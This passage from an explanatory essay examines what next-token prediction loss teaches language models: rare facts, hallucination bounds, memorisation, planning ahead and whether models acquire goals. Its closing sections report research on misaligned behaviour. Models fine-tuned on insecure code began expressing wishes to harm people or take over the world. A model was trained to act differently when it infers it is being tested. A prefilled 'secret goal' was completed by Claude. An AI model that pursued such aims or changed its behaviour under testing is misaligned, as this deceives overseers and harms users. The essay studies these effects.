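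Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. The results also make this estimate look too pessimistic, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are almost certainly far smaller. However, the two studies used different questions.

### Words that a model has seen only once

Before a model can learn facts about a rare word, it needs some idea of what the word means. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests this with sentences such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea". Swapping "cat" and "boat" produces two sentences that make less sense, and a model passes if it gives the original sentences a higher probability. Each word appears in one good sentence and one bad one, so a model can't pass just by giving the more common word a higher probability. Other versions of the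 test swap different forms of the same word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", or break grammatical agreement.

They tested eight kinds of model, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. Accuracy fell by this much between the most frequent words and the rarest:

| What the test measures | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 32 points | 29 points |
| Form of the word | 20 points | 18 points |
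| Agreement | 13 points | 8 points |

Rarity therefore harms knowledge of meaning the most. But the models did better than chance even on words that had appeared only once in training. They may learn something about a word from a single update, or they may infer part of its meaning from the smaller tokens that make it up.

Models trained on the larger collection also did better on rare words that appeared equally often in both collections. They must have learned more from each example, probably because their greater general ability helped them understand the surrounding language.

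Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for neurons, or individual units, that affect rare tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They fixed each neuron in a late stage of the network in turn at its average activity and measured how much the loss changed. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually large effect on rare tokens, and no such group stood out for common tokens. These neurons tended to be active together, but they didn't form a separate module.

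The experiment doesn't show that the neurons store facts, because a neuron that raised or lowered the probability of all rare tokens would also have a large effect, without holding any information about Dante or Florence. The results exclude the rarest tokens, which behaved too erratically to analyse.

### Why facts seen once predict errors

When a model has no way to know a fact, next-token training still teaches it to produce an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern reveals the answer. With at least 99% probability,

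error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements about such facts, and s is the share of those statements whose fact appears only once. E is the number of possible wrong answers. δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives a fairly high probability, it is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training text.

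Suppose there are 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates for each person. If the model is well calibrated, the minimum error rate is

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.18, or 18%

With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.9, and the formula would set no useful minimum.

Even a model with a perfect memory would have the minimum error rate that the formula gives. The formula is based on an estimate, going back to Alan Turing, that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. In the example, about one new question in five concerns a person whose birthday never appeared in training, and a random guess is right only one time in 365. Forgetting would add to these errors. The estimate assumes that people ask about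 each person as often as the training text mentions them.

The model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but the loss discourages this. Suppose that 99% of relevant texts give a date and 1% call the birthday unknown. For an unfamiliar person, the best prediction gives "unknown" a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly over the dates. Raising "unknown" to 50% would increase the expected loss by about 0.92 bits.

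A prediction spread evenly over the 365 dates accurately represents ignorance. The false statement arises only when a program picks one of those dates and prints it as if it were known. In practice, models can do worse. The networks that Zucchet and colleagues trained became overconfident about unfamiliar people as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals.

Kalai and colleagues don't consider such errors inevitable after post-training, which can teach a model to admit ignorance. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, which gives developers a reason to train models to guess. The minimum also doesn't apply to facts that a model can work out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which derived an earlier version of the minimum, distinguishes such facts from arbitrary ones. Better reasoning can therefore correct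 a wrong sum, but it can't supply a birthday that the model has never read.

### Removing memorised text from a model

If facts and reasoning depend on different parts of a model, it should be possible to damage one without damaging the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises as the model's weights move further in a given direction. On average across texts, it is high in directions that many texts rely on and very low in a direction that matters only for one memorised passage, because changing that direction hardly affects the loss on any other text.

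In three of the model's layers, they kept the directions that accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. The model then retained these shares of its original scores:

| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
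| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of facts. It fell by 78% on who runs a company but hardly changed on a country's largest city. Perplexity on a sample of general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about 0.18 nats per token. So the deleted directions had contributed a good deal to ordinary prediction but little to performance on the logic tests.

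The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. One of the logic tests has true-or-false answers, so random guessing would still get half of them right, whereas a model that has lost a memorized passage can't reproduce it by chance. The experiment also used one fairly small model.

The drop in arithmetic performance is harder to classify as a loss of either facts or reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that precise calculation may use directions that few other tasks use. In either case, the "four" in the sentence about the bus passengers could depend on weights much like those that store a rare fact.

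### Where knowledge and reasoning overlap

Factual recall has also improved more slowly than reasoning. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions chosen so that models couldn't work out the answers by reasoning. If factual recall had kept pace with the general abilities of models of a given size, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This shows that models can get much better at reasoning without storing more rare facts. It doesn't show which tokens taught them to reason, because part of the improvement in reasoning came from post-training.

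I would therefore expect the pressure on rare names to produce mostly knowledge, along with a general method for retrieving it.

The retrieval method is also useful for common facts, so training rewards it on more than rare names. Predicting a rare name sometimes requires inference, as with the culprit's name in a detective novel, but most of the evidence from rare words concerns facts that a model either has or hasn't stored.

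Reasoning can also help a model recall facts it has encoded. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models that reasoned before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly. So when a written thought makes a name like "Carrington" easier to predict, memory and reasoning may both have contributed.

Other facts can be either stored or calculated. Albert Einstein was born in March 1879 and died in April 1955, so a model that has stored both dates can calculate that he lived to 76 without storing his age, which leaves space for something else. A model trained on enough text that gives his age may store it instead. Both models could have the same low loss on "76", and only a test with an unfamiliar person's dates would distinguish them.

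## What the distribution of loss implies for goals

As the example of Einstein's age shows, the loss on a token doesn't determine how a model arrives at its prediction. It determines even less about the model's goals, meaning whatever leads it to choose outputs for the outcomes they produce. A model rewarded for representing people's intentions doesn't necessarily have intentions itself, and a model whose loss is lowered by training doesn't necessarily want a low loss. Whether it does, in either case, depends on what training builds.

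### Predicting people without thinking like them

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that training on human text doesn't limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Scientists who write up an experiment only have to report what happened, but a model has to predict the results before it reads them. A person asked for a nonsense word can say anything, while the model has to give a high probability to the word that person chose. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if models came to think as people do in order to solve it. In the same way, an actress can correctly guess which mistakes you would make, and play you making them, without being as prone to them as you are.

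A later reviewer on the same page accepted that the training task is prediction but objected that this doesn't make the trained model a predictor. Another reader defended the post as making a narrower claim, that the loss keeps rewarding better inference after a model reaches human ability. The guessing games support the narrower claim, since GPT-3 predicted text better than people did and later models have kept improving.

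The broader conclusion about how models think is weaker, because real models have limited capacity. One reader compared the task to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program can win a third of its games without decoding anything. Repeating the reasoning that causes a person's systematic mistakes may also be the way to predict them that takes the least capacity. To predict the answers of a pupil who always forgets to carry the one, a model could do the sums and leave out the carrying. Its processing would then resemble the pupil's on those tokens, but might be quite unlike a person's on others.

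### What training shapes and what a model pursues

Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that prediction describes the process that shaped a model, not what the model thinks about. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either, and a monk with an evolved brain can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander also cites Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in six dimensions, and compares lengths by rotating such curves. Next-token training produced this mechanism, which works with line lengths rather than loss.

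Evolution produced animals that want many things, but not the spread of their genes as such. The comparison with evolution is therefore a good reason to doubt that a trained model must want to predict well, but not a reason to think that the model has no goals.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes a similar case about reinforcement learning. Suppose an AI receives a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped choose the action. Training also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If the AI is rewarded for reaching a particular object that is the only red thing in the room, training selects equally for reaching red things. Turner therefore expects reward to be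 at most a secondary motive.

Turner says a similar lesson applies to loss. In the story about Sean and the book, the loss on "box" favours any computation that makes "box" more probable. Tracking what Sean saw does this, and so does linking "thinks" with mistaken beliefs. Training would favour a desire for low loss only if that desire improved the prediction further. It is hard to see how it could, because the model's predictions don't affect which text comes next, and the only way to lower the loss is to predict well.

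In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay covers one class of reinforcement learning methods, which adjust a system's choices directly without using a model of the environment. According to the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Branwen holds that reward is the target for a broad range of methods. This dispute matters for models after post-training but has little bearing on base models, which have never received a reward in this sense.

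### How later tokens train earlier computation

Next-token training sounds short-sighted, but the loss on a token also changes what the model computes many tokens earlier. A transformer produces internal states at every position in a text, and later positions can read them through attention. Write θ(i) for the parameters as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ(j) for the loss on the prediction at position j. The parameters are the same everywhere, so the total gradient adds up their effects at all positions:

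gradient = Σ ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i), over all pairs with j ≥ i

The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token, and the terms with j > i train it to produce internal states that help predict later tokens. A passage with 64 predictions has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, but these counts don't measure how large the terms are.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much the second kind matters. A model might compute something useless for the next token because it will help later, which they call pre-caching. Alternatively, the computations that best predict the next token might also happen to be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they trained a "myopic" version of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 without the terms for j > i. It could still read its earlier internal states, but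 training never adjusted those states to improve predictions of later tokens.

| Model | Loss (presumably in nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the loss by 2.05 nats in the ordinary model and by 1.93 nats, or 94% as much, in the myopic model. Most of the useful information in this small model was therefore a by-product of predicting the next token. The remaining 0.12 nats (about 0.17 bits) per token is still large by the standards of the argument about the last fraction of a bit. It is nearly 700 times the average reduction in the example where one token in 10,000 needs an inference.

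Preparing for later tokens also increased the ordinary model's loss very little. Wu and colleagues trained another model to read the ordinary model's earlier states and use all its capacity at each position to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

These passages were only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range preparation. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as model size increased. Those experiments continued training existing models rather than training from scratch, so they are a less clean test of what myopic training can achieve.

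An artificial task shows that models can learn to calculate values in advance even when those values are seldom needed. The model reads a series of random numbers. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number, but with probability p it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The efficient method is to calculate each sine when the number arrives and store it. With p at 1%, the chance that a stored sine will never be needed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ordinary model still learned to calculate them, reaching a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. But the model had little else to learn, whereas in natural text a rarely useful calculation competes with many others for capacity.

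### Writing towards a rhyme

Predicting an ordinary word can require looking a little way ahead. In a comment on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an Anthropic researcher who worked on it gives the example of answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", a model has to anticipate a word that begins with a vowel. If this raises the probability of "An" from 1/8 to 7/8, it reduces the loss on a very common word by 2.8 bits.

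In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a longer-range case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line, and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features (patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model towards "habit" and also changed the words before it. When the researchers activated features for a chosen word at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either their method missed some plans or the model often writes without one.

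*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word and to write words that prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Some of the smaller models could compute that one dog was left but didn't use that result to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

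The same models planned much less in poetry. The largest completed about 60% of couplets with a full rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, that model rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the rhyme led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the model had a rhyme ready but mostly didn't choose the earlier words to fit it.

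Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls implicit planning a universal mechanism. In the 23 open models it covers, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, changing internal states at the end of a line affected both the rhyme and the words before it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read information about the coming rhyme from the line break in three model families, more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information when writing. A model can therefore contain information about a future word without using it as a plan. This explains at most part of the disagreement, because planning in *What's the plan?* also requires the intermediate words to make the goal word more likely. Differences in the models and interventions may explain the rest.

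The preparation does seem specific to texts that call for it. Ma and Rui could predict the rhyming word from the model's state at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average, far better than they could predict a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* also found that how far ahead models prepare depends on the task, and that their predictions draw most on recent computations. A plan for the end of a line is very different from a goal that persists through a conversation. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the main Qwen-3 models had also been post-trained, so these results don't show how much of the planning came from text prediction alone.

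### Predicting a text and steering it

*Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a LessWrong discussion by habryka and dxu, centers on the gap between preparing for later tokens and choosing what to write. A forward pass is one run through the network that produces one prediction. dxu argues that goal-directed reasoning emerges when it is simpler to specify an outcome than to give rules for every step towards it. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but in a more complex setting there are too many possible paths for such rules, and a system does better by looking for steps that lead to the outcome.

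habryka doubted that next-token training rewards this kind of reasoning over more than one token. At first, part of the argument was that the loss on later tokens has a limited effect on earlier computation. A reader pointed out that it affects all earlier positions, as in the formula above, and habryka accepted the correction. But habryka's main argument survives it. During training, the model always continues the true text and never its own.

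Suppose a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and gives "an" a low probability. Its loss on "an" is high, but the training text still supplies "an" as context for the next prediction, so the model never has to finish a sentence that it began with "a". The loss on later tokens therefore trains what the model computes at earlier positions, but doesn't train it to choose a token there because of what would follow.

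habryka's example is a long problem whose statement will soon drop out of the text that the model can see. Repeating the statement now and then would help to solve the problem. If human writers don't do this, however, a model that predicted such repetitions would have a higher loss. habryka guessed that reinforcement learning might teach the habit with a few hundred to a thousand examples, because the model would then benefit from what it had written.

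A model that did choose its words to make text predictable would write very strangely, preferring repetition to a normal story. Another commenter compared continuations of "Once upon a time, there was a" under OpenAI's davinci-002. A normal story opening of 32 tokens had a total log-probability of about −35.3 nats, and 32 repetitions of "a" had about −23.5. That makes the repetitions more than 100,000 times as likely as that opening. Sampling from the model still produces a normal story nearly every time, because there are vastly more normal stories than repetitions like this.

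dxu replied that a model can acquire goal-directed reasoning by imitating its results. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero trained its network to reproduce the conclusions of searches that examined 800 positions. The network's judgments also improve play in much larger searches, so whatever it learned was not limited to the size of the searches it had imitated. In the same way, a model that predicts the writing of people who work towards conclusions might learn some of how they do it. It could then continue an argument towards its conclusion without ever having been rewarded for getting there.

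The discussion took place before AI could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Imitation had already taken models further than habryka expected, and habryka worried that training on outcomes would bring a sudden jump in ability. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3, which differ far more in ability than in loss, fits this worry.

### Few tokens and general mechanisms

If only a few tokens depend on what people want, one might expect training to produce a collection of local habits, such as the link between "thinks" and mistaken beliefs. Hanna and Ameisen's results support this. The mechanism that chose between "a" and "an" differed from the one that handled rhymes. They suggest that a model may learn to plan in one situation and not another because the first affects its loss more and it lacks the capacity for both. They expect a patchwork of planning abilities, with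 the common cases learned first, much as in the quantization model.

But small average reductions in loss can add up to a large total, and a single mechanism, such as the lookup that Prakash and colleagues found, can produce them across many kinds of text. The pressure to represent attitudes and intentions may also not be sparse, since they affect many common words.

Sparse loss is therefore weak evidence against general mechanisms for reasoning about goals. But such a mechanism isn't itself a goal, because the lookup works for any character and any object and has no tendency to bring about one outcome over another. For the model to have a goal of its own, something has to direct that reasoning toward the same outcome in many different situations.

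### The goals of characters and the goals of a model

A good predictor represents the goals of whoever is writing or speaking, as Andreas argued. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was continuing a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. The model had to represent what each character knew and wanted, and their goals conflict, so it can hardly have shared them all.

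A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes janus, who calls models trained on a predictive loss "simulators" because repeatedly sampling from their predictions can generate a whole text. On this view, the goals belong to the characters in the text and change when the text changes. A goal of the model's own would push its predictions in the same direction whichever character was speaking.

Suppose a story is equally likely to continue in either of two ways, and a model favours one because of some goal. Next-token training discourages this preference, but only weakly if the preference is small.

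| Probabilities the model gives | Added loss, on average |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 bits |
| 51% and 49% | 0.0003 bits |
| 60% and 40% | 0.03 bits |

The penalty grows roughly with the square of the bias, so a bias one tenth as large adds about a hundredth as much loss. A goal that had no effect on predictions of the training text would not raise the loss unless it took up capacity the model needed elsewhere, but there would also be no reason for training to produce such a goal. The loss therefore makes a strong, constant preference unlikely in a base model, but it does not rule out a slight or dormant one.

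### What post-training adds

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, much of the Assistant's goal-like behaviour would come from what the model learned in pretraining.

The best evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentioned no such aims. Marks and colleagues explain that a programmer who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. When the requests asked for insecure code, training on the same code didn't cause the broad change. The difference therefore came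 from what the code implied about the character writing it.

Further training on plain statements about a model can also change how it behaves. Researchers trained Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) to its code only when someone is testing it. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being tested.

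Interpretability research also provides evidence that post-training reuses the base model's concepts. Tools that break a base model's internal activity into features usually still work after post-training. If researchers turn on features that are active when people in the training text are secretive or sarcastic, the Assistant behaves in those ways. These findings don't measure how much of the Assistant's behaviour the reused concepts explain.

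A stated goal may also have little influence on what a model does. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Its answer to the user was otherwise harmless. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips, which are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The model most likely supplied the kind of secret an AI character in such a text would have.

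None of this rules out a source of goals outside the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. In one, the underlying model has purposes of its own and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. In the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. They are unsure how completely the idea of a selected character explains the behaviour of AI assistants, or how this will change as training changes.

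With enough reinforcement learning, a tendency to pursue certain results could become part of the model whichever character it is playing. The base model already represents many people's goals and has some ability to prepare for later words, and reinforcement learning rewards it for choosing words by their results. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model trained on its own output also faces more pressure to plan, because it has to continue from the results of planning badly. If it writes "a" where it needed "an", it has to continue from there, and if it makes a mistake in a proof, it loses the reward at the end. No experiment described here measures how far this tendency has developed.
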